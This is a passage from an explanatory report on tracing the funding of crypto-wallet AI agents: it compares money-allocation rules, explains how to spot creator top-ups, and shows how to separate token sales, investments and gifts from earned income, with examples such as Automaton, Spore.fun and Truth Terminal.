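Step 4 of the search needs a rule for deciding which money a payment spends, because the blockchains agents usually use, such as Ethereum and Base, don't record this. An address on these chains has a single balance for each token, and spending lowers that balance. A Bitcoin transaction, by contrast, names the earlier payments it spends, so mixing occurs only when it combines several of them. *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability* (2026) observes that tracing on Ethereum "lacks a de facto standard heuristic". In *D’Aloia*, however, the judge concluded, on evidence described in the judgment as thin, that Tether could follow individual USDT through a mixture. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a ledger of balances, and nobody had produced the records.

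Courts met this problem in bank accounts two centuries ago. In Clayton's Case (1816), a bank owed a customer named Clayton £1,717 when one of its partners died. The surviving partners kept taking Clayton's deposits and paying out withdrawals until the bank failed, and Clayton then claimed against the dead partner's estate. The court matched the withdrawals to the oldest deposits first, so it treated the £1,717 as already repaid and the estate owed nothing. This rule is called *first in, first out*, or FIFO.

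Re Hallett's Estate (1880) concerned a solicitor who had paid a client's money into his personal bank account and then drawn on it. The court presumed that he had spent his own money first, because he had no right to spend the client's. This presumption orders spending by who owns the money, regardless of when it arrived. It has no obvious use for an ordinary agent's wallet, where neither the creator nor a paying customer has done anything wrong.

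Roscoe v Winder, reported in 1915, added a limit. A man put £455 of someone else's money into his own account. The balance fell to £25, then later deposits raised it to £358 by the time he died. The court let the owner trace only £25, because everything above that had to be new money. Under this *lowest intermediate balance* rule, the amount left from a deposit cannot exceed the lowest balance since the deposit was made.

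When innocent people's money has been mixed, courts often prefer to share what remains in proportion, or *pro rata*. The English Court of Appeal did so in 1991 for investors in Barlow Clowes, a failed investment firm, holding that *first in, first out*, or FIFO, should give way where it would be impractical or unjust. *Last in, first out*, or LIFO, comes from accounting, where it is one way to calculate the cost of goods sold. *Tracing Money Flows in the Multi-Token Cryptocurrency Network* (2026) lists it among the rules researchers have applied to Bitcoin.

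The Bitcoin literature started with the question of what to do about stolen coins. In *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (2014), Möser, Böhme and Breuker considered how a blacklist might treat a payment that combined clean and stolen money. Under a policy called *poison*, any stolen input makes the whole payment worthless. Under *haircut*, the payment loses value in proportion to the stolen share, so three bitcoins of which one is stolen count as two. In their example, a theft of 7 bitcoins destroys 20 bitcoins of value under poison and 7 under haircut.

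Anderson and colleagues argued that Bitcoin researchers had overlooked Clayton's Case. They used FIFO and haircut to trace coins from 132 known crimes forward to 2016. For the 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoins from the hosting company Linode, haircut tainted 2,694,051 addresses and FIFO tainted 371,544. For the 2014 theft from Flexcoin, haircut tainted 1,429,794 addresses and FIFO tainted 18,208. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) reports that when researchers applied poison and haircut to a couple of major thefts from 2014, more than 90% of the wallets active in 2017 carried some taint.

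Later assessments mostly agree about the spread. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) calls haircut more practical than poison but still less suitable for tracking, because it marks so many transactions. *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020), a survey, rates FIFO as more precise than either, but cautions that its order may be wrong in some cases. That caution deserves more weight than it usually gets, because marking fewer addresses doesn't show that FIFO marks the right ones. For money in a common balance, there may be no fact about which dollar left first. The law professor Andrew Kull called FIFO "just a convention" in a press article quoted in the *D'Aloia* judgment.

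Anderson and colleagues also claim that FIFO can be run backward but haircut can't, because haircut loses information. This limitation matters when checking a coin against the whole history of Bitcoin. It matters less when tracing one agent's funds, because an investigator with a complete ledger can start from the first receipt and calculate the shares forward.

### One balance, several answers

Suppose a creator deposits $100 in an agent's wallet. A customer pays $40, and the agent spends $60. Another customer pays $20, and the agent spends $50. The wallet now holds $50. The last three columns show how much of the balance came from customers under each rule.

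| Event | Balance | FIFO | Pro rata | LIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator deposits $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Customer pays $40 | $140 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Agent spends $60 | $80 | $40 | $22.86 | $0 |
| Customer pays $20 | $100 | $60 | $42.86 | $20 |
| Agent spends $50 | $50 | $50 | $21.43 | $0 |
| **Earned share of the final balance** | | **100%** | **43%** | **0%** |

Under FIFO, the agent spends the creator's $100 and then $10 from the first customer, so the remaining $50 came from customers. Under LIFO, it spends each customer's payment soon after receiving it, so the remaining $50 is the creator's. Under poison, the whole $50 counts as the creator's if the investigator chooses to treat the creator's money as the contaminant, and as earned if the investigator chooses customers' money.

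The lowest intermediate balance rule doesn't narrow the range here, because the balance never fell below $50 and either the creator's deposit or the customers' $60 could account for all of that. The rule is more useful when a wallet is nearly empty. If the balance had dropped to $5 before any customer paid, no more than $5 of the creator's deposit could be left, whether traced by FIFO, LIFO or pro rata. Such low points are worth looking for in a real ledger because they can make the choice among those three methods almost irrelevant.

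A cryptographic proof wouldn't settle this either. Kavousi and colleagues let the payer choose which incoming transfers to include in the proof, so that honest users can leave out money they never wanted. If the agent sent its last $50, its owner could in principle cite either the customers' $60 or the creator's $100 as the source.

The rules differ in the opposite direction for money the agent has already spent. Under FIFO, the whole balance is earned, but customers paid for only $10 of the $110 in spending, or 9%. Their share is 35% under pro rata and 55% under LIFO. A creator who cites the FIFO balance as evidence that the agent supports itself is therefore using the rule that attributes the least spending to customers.

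The right test of whether an agent funds itself is to compare its income with its spending, which avoids having to choose which dollar paid which bill. Customers paid $60 and the agent spent $110, so income covered 55% of spending. Anyone with the ledger will get the same figure, because it depends only on the totals. The other $50 must have come from the creator, since there was no other money in the wallet.

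The 55% assumes that the customers are independent, and checking this may require tracing their money too. The result can then depend on the allocation rule again, as it did with address A, where the creator's part of a $30 payment was $10, $20 or $30 depending on the rule. It is best to report that range and then ask what the creator's payment to the customer was for. Splitting the receipt to the cent would give a false impression of accuracy.

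### When somebody has to divide a balance

Normally nobody needs to know whose money is in an agent's wallet unless somebody wants to freeze or recover particular funds. A customer who paid for an answer and received it, for example, has no claim on the payment.

Suppose the first customer's $40 was stolen, and the victim finds the agent's wallet with $50 in it. Under FIFO, $30 of that balance is stolen money, compared with about $11 under pro rata and none under LIFO. Poison would justify freezing all $50. Anderson and colleagues imagine exchanges routinely seizing the stolen part of a deposit and returning it to its owner, which would require a rule for deciding how much of the deposit is stolen.

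In court, the rule depends on the law and on who is competing for the money. The High Court of Justice noted that English courts don't apply FIFO between a victim and a wrongdoer. For people who are equally innocent, an earlier English ruling named three options: FIFO, simple pro rata and a *rolling charge*. Simple pro rata divides the money in proportion to what each person put in, which gives customers $18.75 of the final $50 in the example. The rolling charge recalculates everybody's share whenever money leaves, which gives customers the $21.43 in the table. The judge in *D'Aloia* held that other methods are possible in fraud cases if they rest on proper evidence and treat innocent victims alike. Tracing alone doesn't settle the claim, because the judge also recognized a defense for somebody who gives value for USDT in good faith and without notice of the fraud. An agent's owner who sold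 a service to a thief might have that defense.

In the same case, the victim's expert applied no consistent rule. One wallet on the trail began with about 781,000 USDT and received 183,000 that supposedly included the victim's money. After two small payments out and one in, it received another 500,000. The next day it sent out 400,000, which the expert said included the victim's money. FIFO would have taken all 400,000 from the opening balance, and LIFO would have taken it all from the 500,000. Only a proportional split would have drawn on the 183,000, for about 49,000 of the payment.

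The expert cited FIFO (first in, first out) in the report but used a different method, which ignored opening balances and other people's deposits and followed the largest payment out. The judge pointed out that the result depended on who the client was. Someone tracing the 500,000 could have used the same method to claim the same 400,000. The judge said that FIFO is also arbitrary, but equally so for everyone. The judge rejected the tracing evidence, and the claims against the exchange that relied on it failed.

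## Recognizing top-ups from the creator

The trail behind a payment often ends at an unlabeled address. If that address belongs to the agent's creator, the payment is a creator top-up, so an investigator needs a list of the creator's addresses before sorting the receipts. Public registries supply only part of that list. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs of x402 payments, that declaring ownership of an agent is voluntary, that nobody verifies the declarations, and that most participants don't make one.

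### Finding the creator's addresses

The search for the creator of an agent in the ERC-8004 registry should start with the first owner, because the current owner may have bought the agent and had no part in setting it up. Each new registration leaves a log entry that looks like a transfer from the "zero address", which nobody controls, and the recipient in that entry is the first owner. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) collects these entries along with later transfers, so anyone can check whether an agent has changed hands. If it has, money from the buyer is no more independent than money from the creator, because the buyer now controls the agent. The buyer's money should be listed separately in the accounts from the date of the sale.

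Some agents have their own contract, such as a token or a programmable wallet, and a blockchain explorer shows the address that deployed it. That address may belong to a factory, a contract that creates wallets for many unrelated people, so Ling and colleagues don't group wallets just because the same factory deployed them. An ordinary wallet has no deployer. Some agent software also asks for a creator address during setup, but entering an address doesn't prove that someone holds its key.

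The first funder is weaker evidence. A new Ethereum wallet usually needs ether for network fees before it can do anything, and the person who set up the wallet usually sends that ether. But an agent that only buys and sells through x402 may never need ether, because facilitators pay the fees, so its first money could come from a customer. It could also come from an exchange, which funds wallets for many customers who may have no other connection. *ZAPs* (2026), a scheme for distributing crypto rewards, groups wallets by first funder only after removing exchanges and bridges, which accounted for 39 funders in its trial.

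A wallet's apparent first funder can be fake. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that scammers had faked almost every apparent funder of one group of wallets. Scammers create counterfeit stablecoins with familiar names and send them from addresses that resemble real ones. Investigators should check the token's contract and compare whole addresses, including the middle characters.

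Public statements vary in reliability more than any other evidence. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which describes an agent on a public blockchain, states that a patron had paid the agent's bills there. This admission is credible because few people would invent a subsidy. Claims of independence deserve less weight. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, Tiphis claims to pay for computing with USDC and reports a balance of about $7.61, but gives no income figure and doesn't identify who supplied the USDC.

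| Evidence, strongest first | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's admission that an address is theirs | Few people invent a subsidy, and a signed message from the address proves possession of its key | The creator may omit other addresses |
| First owner in the registry | The first owner could choose the agent's wallet and edit its description | The first owner may be a platform or the agent's own wallet |
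| Contract deployer | Only the holder of the deploying key could have done it | The deployer may be a factory or launch service |
| Creator address in the configuration | The person setting up the agent entered it | Anyone can type any address |
| First funder | The person who sets up a wallet often funds it | An exchange, a customer or a stranger may have sent the first money |

Two clues that agree are stronger evidence than either alone. If the first funder also deployed the agent's token, that funder is probably the creator. An agent that regularly sends part of its surplus to one wallet may also be paying its developer, an arrangement Qu and colleagues describe.

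### The creator behind an Automaton

For example, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the open-source agent template from the first section, generates an Ethereum wallet when somebody first runs it and uses that wallet to sign in to Conway's services. It also asks for a name, an opening instruction and a creator address. That address is the obvious one to check for top-ups, but the software stores it in the agent's configuration, which an outsider may not be able to read.

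The registry may not identify an agent's creator. According to Conway Research, each automaton registers on Base, and the wallet from its first run serves as its identity. The registered owner may therefore be the agent's own wallet. The first funder is a more useful clue than usual for these agents, because the new wallet is empty and the agent has to pay for computing before it can earn anything. The first money probably comes from the creator or, if another automaton made the agent, from that parent.

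The agent buys servers and model use from Conway Cloud, Conway's computing service, which accepts stablecoins. Its credit balance there determines how it behaves.

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the most capable models and runs scheduled checks often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little model time as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
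| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

*The Fight for Web4* (Peaster and Christopher, 2026) describes the agent as watching its wallet balance, whereas Conway Research's documentation ties the tiers to credits. The difference matters for tracing because a creator who buys credits directly for the agent may leave no transfer in its wallet.

Conway Research writes that "honest work that others voluntarily pay for" is the only path to survival. But the same document gives creators a command for funding their agents, with $5 as the example, so an automaton can survive on its creator's money. An agent that stops when its balance reaches zero needs money but doesn't have to earn it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* gives its own agent a similar mechanism, in which the blockchain program deducts a charge every cycle and rejects the cycle if the agent's account is too low. The paper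 presents this as only the spending half of self-support and describes an agent that also earns enough to cover its costs as "not yet realised".

### Signs of repeated top-ups

A creator who keeps an agent running often sends round amounts from one address, on regular dates or whenever the balance runs low. Each of these signs also has ordinary explanations. Ling and colleagues point out that x402 customers may send identical payments because the price is fixed, and that an agent on a schedule may pay at exact intervals. A loyal subscriber may also make repeated payments from one address.

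Uniform amounts are better evidence when the sender isn't buying anything at a fixed price. *ZAPs* measures uniformity within a group of wallets by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which also works for deposits. Three deposits of $98, $100 and $102 give about 0.02, while $20, $75 and $205 give 0.78. In a case connected with the payment service lnpay, Ling and colleagues found that one funder had started 337 wallets with exactly $50 or $40 each.

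Round refills at a zero balance may come from the agent itself. Browser Use, a service that lets agents operate a web browser, adds $5 of credit by default with each x402 payment. When the credit runs out, Browser Use's software automatically pays again from the agent's wallet. The platform account then shows repeated round deposits from one sender, although the agent is only moving its own money.

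### Testing whether deposits follow the balance

An agent's balance falls between deposits, so it tends to be lowest just before the next one, even if the sender pays on the first of every month and never looks at the wallet. Checking whether deposits arrive when the balance is low therefore isn't enough to identify top-ups.

A better test compares the time between deposits with the balance just before each deposit. If the sender is watching the balance, deposits come sooner when the agent spends quickly and later when it spends slowly, so the balance before each deposit stays roughly the same. If the sender follows a calendar, deposits are evenly spaced and the balance varies.

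Suppose an agent with no other income receives five deposits of $100 from one address.

| Date | Days since the last deposit | Balance just before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | | $11 |
| 24 March | 21 | $9 |
| 2 April | 9 | $12 |
| 30 April | 28 | $8 |
| 14 May | 14 | $10 |

The longest gap between deposits is three times the shortest, but the balance before each deposit stays between $8 and $12. A person or program is apparently refilling the wallet when about $10 remains. The balance used in this test should include prepaid credits as well as the money in the wallet. Two or three deposits would be too few to show this, because the pattern could easily be chance.

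A creator who pays on fixed dates will fail this test, so a sender who fails it may still be the creator. Customers can also pass it, because an automaton in the critical tier looks for any source of revenue and may find more real buyers when it is nearly out of money. Fortune Cat sends distress signals when its credits fall below ten cents, and a sympathetic stranger could respond with a tip. The investigator therefore has to check what the agent supplied in return. If it supplied nothing, the deposit is a top-up if it came from the creator and a gift if it came from anyone else.

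### Platforms that fund many agents

Custodial platforms, which top up many users' agents from one treasury, can produce all of these signs. If a platform sends an agent $90 whenever the agent's balance falls to $10, the deposits will pass the balance test.

To tell a platform from a creator, the investigator needs to look at the sender's other transfers. Ling and colleagues use a shared funder to group wallets only if nearly all of the funder's transfers go to wallets and a recipient that belong together. A platform normally doesn't meet this condition, because the wallets it funds pay many different sellers. Even when a funder does meet it, Ling and colleagues don't treat that as proof of a single controller and look for other signs, such as the recipient sending money back to the funder. Bitquery found a wallet that had funded 20 x402 relaying wallets in nearly identical installments,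 which made a common operator very likely, but it could not identify the operator.

A platform's transfer to an agent may be earnings if customers paid the platform, but it is a creator top-up if the money came from the agent's creator, for example through a $90 card payment to the platform. The accounts therefore need the platform's records to show who paid.

### When the platform pays too

A platform may also supply computing for less than it costs. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 interview with Sigil Wen, Conway's founder, about the first weeks of Automaton. According to the summary, Wen was loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, agents were using them up within minutes, and Wen had maxed out personal credit cards trying to keep up. In a note in the project's documentation, Wen also mentions buying more servers for Conway Cloud.

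This support is separate from what an agent's creator provides. Wen signs the note "Creator", but anyone else who downloads the template and sets up an agent is that agent's creator. Suppose this person buys $20 of credits, and the agent uses them for computing that costs Conway $30. The wallet and the creator's receipts both show a cost of $20, which leaves out the $10 that Conway paid.

The interview summary doesn't include how much agents paid Conway, so the size of the subsidy is unknown. If they paid the full cost, Wen was advancing money and would get it back. Even then, the agents depended on Wen's credit, because an agent with USDC in its wallet still needs Conway to have a server available. Tracing payments into the agent's wallet won't reveal this kind of support, because it never enters the wallet. An investigator would need to compare the platform's prices with its costs, or at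 least with what other providers charge.

### Loans, waived fees and fresh wallets

A loan from the creator keeps an agent running just as a gift does. The ledger should count it as a top-up when it arrives and subtract any repayments. If a creator lends $200 and receives $50 back, the net support is $150. The dates also matter, because a loan that arrives on 30 June and is repaid on 2 July can inflate the half-year balance.

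Fee waivers are easier to miss. If a creator runs a marketplace and charges other agents a 5% commission but exempts their own, the exemption is a top-up worth 5% of the agent's sales there. When a facilitator pays network fees for everyone, the support comes from the platform. Bitquery estimated that in August 2026 these fees were about a fifth of a typical agent payment on Base, where the median payment was 0.6 cents. Fees that small would barely affect an agent that charges ten cents a question, but could determine whether one charging half a cent covers its costs.

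Such support can end without notice from the creator. Coinbase, the largest facilitator on Base, began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026. Ling and colleagues found that the largest sustained fall in x402 payments began that day, but they don't attribute all of it to the fee because some large groups of wallets also shut down within weeks.

A creator can hide direct top-ups by sending them from a new wallet. A wallet deserves a closer look if it appeared shortly before its first deposit to the agent, has paid nobody else and received no service in return. Tracing its leftover money may connect it to the creator. Exchanges typically give each customer a separate deposit address. *Tutela* (2022), a tool for assessing privacy on Ethereum, finds these addresses by looking for ones that pass on nearly the same amount to an exchange soon after receiving it. If the new wallet and a known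 creator wallet both send money to the same deposit address, they probably have the same owner.

The method can fail when people use a deposit address to collect payments from others. If a freelancer asks clients to pay straight into an exchange account, all those clients would look like one person. A creator can also make a top-up look like a sale by paying for the agent's service from a new wallet. Payments from such a wallet should stay unresolved until the investigator has tested whether the customer is independent.

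### Why large inflows don't identify the payer

The analytics firm Chainalysis found that wallets using x402 on Base receive roughly 12 times as much capital as typical Base users' wallets, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The x402 wallets are also newer, averaging 197 days old compared with 423. The article interprets the larger inflows as deliberate funding to sustain activity. That may be right, but neither the size of the inflows nor a wallet's balance shows who provided the money.

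The figure also isn't specific to AI agents, since any program can use x402. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, Hodge estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining x402 commerce appeared to come from agents.

Inflows can also count the same money many times. If two wallets send the same $100 back and forth until each has received it 12 times, each has $1,200 of inflows, although no new money came in. Something similar happened in the lnpay group, whose 337 wallets received $1,261,430 through x402. Ling and colleagues traced only $314 of that to payers outside the group.

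## Separating token sales, investments and gifts from earnings

An agent can receive money from people other than its creator without earning it. Somebody who buys the agent's token, invests in the project or sends a donation may have no connection with the creator, but hasn't paid for anything the agent does. To classify a payment, an investigator has to find out what the payer got in return, and the blockchain often records only the payment.

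### How an agent raises money from its own token

Virtuals Protocol is a platform where people create agents and launch tokens tied to them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of token-funded investment agents, reports that the platform had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. A creator pays 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, and the new token starts trading on a *bonding curve*, a contract that sells the token and raises its price as people buy. According to the crypto outlet Forkast, the price depends only on how many tokens are in circulation, so a buyer never has to wait for a seller.

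A guide titled *Virtuals* gives an example. A creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL on the first purchase gets 24.8% of the supply, and the token then has a market value of about 10,600 VIRTUAL. Both figures fit a common formula in which the contract starts with a notional reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL. If the first buyer pays in x, the results are:

share of supply = x / (6,000 + x)

market value = (6,000 + x)² / 6,000

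A 1% fee reduces the 2,000 VIRTUAL to 1,980, which is 24.8% of 7,980. The market value is more than five times the total buyers have paid, because it applies the latest price to every token, including those nobody has bought.

None of the purchase money goes to the agent, so an agent can have a successful launch and still be unable to pay its server bill. The money stays in the curve contract, which uses it to pay people who sell their tokens back. Once about 42,000 VIRTUAL has built up, the platform moves the token to Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, and locks the money in the trading pool there for ten years.

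To get money from its token, the agent usually needs a *treasury*, a wallet that holds the project's assets. The project allocates some of the tokens to the treasury for free, so the ledger should record the number of tokens and no income. The treasury gets money when it sells them. This sale has to be an exception to the earlier rule for swaps, which leaves them out because the agent only exchanges something it already owns. Selling the agent's own token brings in outsiders' money for the first time, much as issuing shares does for a company. The full sale price is investor money, unless the buyer is the creator, in which case it is a creator top-up.

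The platform also charges a 1% fee on later trades, and accounts of who receives it differ. Forkast reports that 70% goes to the creator and 30% to the protocol from the first trade on the curve. TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*, which cites the platform's white paper, has the protocol keeping the whole fee until the token moves to Uniswap, with the 70/30 split starting then. Transfers from the fee contract would settle the question for any particular agent. In both versions the creator receives the 70%, not the agent. If the creator passes it on, it is a top-up, because the creator was free to keep it. (Card payments from customers are different, since the customers paid for the agent's work.)

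| Event | What the blockchain shows | How to book it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of the agent | The creator pays 100 VIRTUAL | Initial cost, not a running cost |
| Purchase on the curve | VIRTUAL enters the curve contract and tokens go to the buyer | No entry, since the agent received nothing |
| Allocation to the treasury | Tokens arrive with no payment in return | Number of tokens, no income |
| Sale of treasury tokens | Tokens leave and another currency arrives, usually in one transaction | Investor money |
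| Trading fees paid to the agent | Repeated transfers from a fee contract | A separate line for token fees |
| Trading fees the creator passes on | A transfer from the creator's wallet | Creator top-up |
| Private investment | A large payment from one address, perhaps with tokens going back months later | Investor money |

A private investment is easily mistaken for a large sale. If the payer later receives tokens, that strongly suggests an investment, but a purchase of company shares may leave no further trace, and then only the contract can show what the payment was for. Private investments are common. Yu and colleagues counted 182 AI-related crypto ventures that raised $1.87 billion in 229 rounds between September 2024 and December 2025. Only 52 of these ventures were also in their list of 1,900 projects with traded tokens. Token purchases and share purchases need separate lines because,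 as the crypto guide Coin Bureau points out, owning an agent's token doesn't automatically mean owning part of the business.

Forkast reports that users of agents on Virtuals also pay for each request in VIRTUAL, which goes straight to the agent's wallet. Because the same wallet may also receive VIRTUAL from token sales, the investigator has to check which contract sent it. Coin Bureau also recommends separating service activity from token trading. It cites the platform's own count of 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in agent revenue by 7 October 2026, or about $1.79 a job. These totals don't show whether the customers are independent.

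### Treasury gains and holders' losses

Yu and colleagues calculated profits and losses for 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain and for 925,323 wallets that had held the agents' tokens. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries had combined paper gains of $34.3 million, and the holders had combined losses of $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peak prices.

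Holders' losses are a poor guide to how much investor money an agent received. Much of what late buyers lost probably went to people who had bought earlier, without passing through an agent's wallet. The holders who came out ahead gained about $2.2 billion, and 1% of them took 81.4% of it. The treasuries also mostly held other projects' tokens, while the holders' results depended on the agent's own token.

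The treasury gains aren't a measure of earnings either. Yu and colleagues worked from each wallet's end-of-day balance. They treated any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale, and matched sales to the oldest purchases first. They acknowledge that this method can't distinguish a purchase from a transfer, a gift or newly created tokens.

Suppose a treasury receives a million of its own tokens at launch, when each is worth a tenth of a cent, and later sells them for five cents each. The method records a purchase for $1,000, a sale for $50,000 and a trading profit of $49,000. But the treasury only sold its own token, so the whole $50,000 is investor money. Gifts can produce the opposite error. If a fan sends an agent tokens worth $10,000 and their value falls to $500, the method shows a loss of $9,500, although the agent paid nothing and is $500 better off.

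Past gains also don't show how much money is left. The trading agent Eliza, formerly called ai16z, had a large cumulative treasury gain in the study. Its treasury was once worth almost $23 million, but on 30 November 2025 it held $138,957. A token's market value is an even worse guide. Another trading agent, Axelrod, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

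The same study found a link between how agents get their money and how visible their trades are to outsiders. Yu and colleagues chose ten investment projects and rated the visibility of each one's trades as low, medium or high. The four that had raised money through public tokens rated medium or high. The four that managed money in individual users' wallets all rated low, because their activity was spread over many private wallets and they had no public treasury. Of the other two, which fit neither group, Alpha Arena used its backers' own capital and rated high.

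Ten hand-picked projects can't establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a public token leaves records and gives its holders a reason to check them. If the pattern is general, the agents whose accounts are easiest to draw up will tend to be those funded by speculation. When agents work from users' wallets, the money they manage also has to be separated from their income. Giza, one of the four, managed about $6.9 million through 30,000 agents, but that money belongs to the users, and only the fees they pay for the service could be income.

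### Spore.fun: agents that launch tokens to stay running

Spore.fun, the experiment in which agents issue tokens and breed successors, shows what an agent's accounts look like when token buyers are meant to pay for everything. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months, using 17,232 social media posts, blockchain records and interviews with two Spore.fun developers.

Each agent launches a token on Pump.fun, a Solana site that uses bonding curves. The agent's treasury pays for computing on Phala Network, whose team built the experiment. If the token's market value reaches $500,000, the agent creates a child with its own wallet and token. An agent that misses the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts itself down, and any money left goes to a shared treasury. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 it was the only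 one still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

The project's rules require agents to generate their own wealth, and in one sense the surviving agent did, since token buyers had no obligation to support it. But they were buying something to resell, and Hu and Rong describe no paying customers, so the money counts as investor money. Success also depended heavily on other traders. Automated buyers called *snipers* watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought the first tokens in the same block, which wiped out one generation. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice, and their labor was a cost of running the agents even though no treasury paid for it.

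Money that a parent agent spends on a child's launch is a creator top-up in the child's accounts, because the parent set the child up, but an internal transfer in accounts for the whole family. Some parents were also supposed to receive a share of their children's profits, and those payments cancel out in the family accounts too. Phala's bills need a separate check because Phala both built the experiment and supplied the computing. Hu and Rong explain how the agents were supposed to pay for computing but not how much they paid, so the size of any discount is unknown.

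### Truth Terminal's backer and its tokens

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released on the social network X in 2024. It gained a wealthy private backer and a large holding of tokens, and published accounts of both differ.

On 9 July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address that the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Hu and Rong and Yu and colleagues call this an investment. Helm, writing in the technology outlet The Information, calls it a gift, and Protos calls it a grant but says that Andreessen "invested in a human". The payment should be classed as a grant, absent evidence that Andreessen received a stake or a right to repayment. Protos also reports that Andreessen knew the money was going to Ayrey, who controlled the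 bot. If Ayrey decided how to spend it, the accounts should record that.

Truth Terminal is best known for promoting GOAT, a token based on an old internet joke. Hu and Rong appear to be mistaken in writing that the bot issued the token. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) and the crypto outlet DL News both attribute GOAT to an anonymous creator who took the idea from the bot's posts, and Protos reports Ayrey's admission that neither Ayrey nor the bot created it. If the bot had issued GOAT and sold some from its treasury, the proceeds would have been investor money. But because somebody else launched the token, the GOAT that people sent to the bot's wallet was a gift.

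The reported amounts cover different assets at different times, and most are market valuations rather than money received.

| Date | Reported amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | About $50,000 | Andreessen's bitcoin | Protos |
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | The Solana wallet, including 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000 | Arkham |
| Later in October 2024 | Over $7 million, then $4.4 million the same day | Half the supply of another token, SCOOP | Blockworks |
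| 23 January 2025 | Over $7.41 million | The wallet's remaining Fartcoin | CryptoRank |
| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | Assets under management | Yu and colleagues |

The October figures come from *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analytics firm Arkham, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* (2024). *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* says the bot's promotion raised the value of its GOAT to over $1 million. That increase is a gain on a gift. The news site Index.vn values the whole wallet at about $40 million but dates that value to April 2024, before Andreessen had sent anything, so the figure isn't usable without the underlying data.

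Gifts of new tokens need a different rule from gifts of stablecoins. The ledger should record how many tokens arrived and leave the dollar amount blank until the agent sells them. A new token's price can drop quickly, as SCOOP's did when it fell by more than a third in one day, and a quoted price is a poor guide to what half of a token's supply would sell for.

A blockchain can show tokens leaving a wallet without showing their sale price. In January 2025 the wallet transferred 15 million Fartcoin in a private deal, according to the crypto data site CryptoRank. At the $1.45 price quoted on 23 January, those tokens would have been worth about $21.8 million. But a buyer taking so many at once might expect a discount, and Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that this buyer also had to promise to hold them "responsibly". Only the contract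 or the matching payment would show how much the project received.

Much of the bot's wealth may have moved to other addresses, so the drop to $17,485 doesn't prove that the bot spent it. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that a new foundation took over the wallet's assets, and CryptoRank mentions a new treasury.

Some of the bot's tokens could count as earnings. Blockworks compares the bot's wallet to a billboard because anyone could promote a token by sending some there. By late October 2024, the wallet had received more than 300 kinds of token. Tokens that promoters sent unasked were gifts, even if the promoters hoped for a mention, but any sent because Ayrey or the bot had agreed to post about them would be advertising income. To count tokens as earnings, an investigator would need to find an agreement made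 before the transfer.

It is also doubtful that this wallet was the agent's. Blockworks noted that the bot could not sign transactions, and IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet. At that stage, then, Ayrey decided whether to pay any bills from it.

### Are token fees and trading profits earnings?

Token trading fees are hard to classify even when a contract pays them directly to the agent. Like an exchange's commission, they come from outsiders, can continue for years, and don't require the agent to give up any tokens. But the traders aren't paying for the agent's work, and they would owe the same fee if the agent did nothing. The income also depends on the token's price. If the price falls 93% and people trade the same number of tokens, fees of $1,000 become $70. People usually trade less after a price collapses, which reduces the fees further.

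Trading profits are closer to earnings. When an agent buys a token and sells it for more, the profit comes from the market, normally from a stranger, and the agent may have done real work to find the opportunity. But somebody had to supply the capital. With $90,000 in a savings product that pays 4% a year, the invented agent could pay its $300 monthly bill indefinitely without answering a single customer's question. It would no longer need regular payments from its creator, provided the creator couldn't withdraw the $90,000, but its income still wouldn't come from customers.

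Yu and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's trading profits with what the same capital would have made if simply held in a major cryptocurrency. If the creator supplied $5,000 and the agent made $60 in a month when holding the coins would have made $50, trading added $10. A human may deserve credit for some of that $10. Developers of ElizaOS, the framework behind Eliza, told Yu and colleagues that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. An agent that trades on its creator's ideas receives unpaid help, which belongs on the same separate line as the creator's repair work.

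The accounts are useful even before either dispute is settled, as long as they list each kind of receipt on its own line. Suppose the invented agent has a full running cost of $300 for the month and the following accounts.

| Receipt | Amount | Running total as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | $75 | 25% |
| Trading profit on capital from the creator | $60 | 45% |
| Fees on trades in the agent's token | $90 | 75% |
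| Sale of treasury tokens | $120 | 115% |
| Donations | $45 | 130% |

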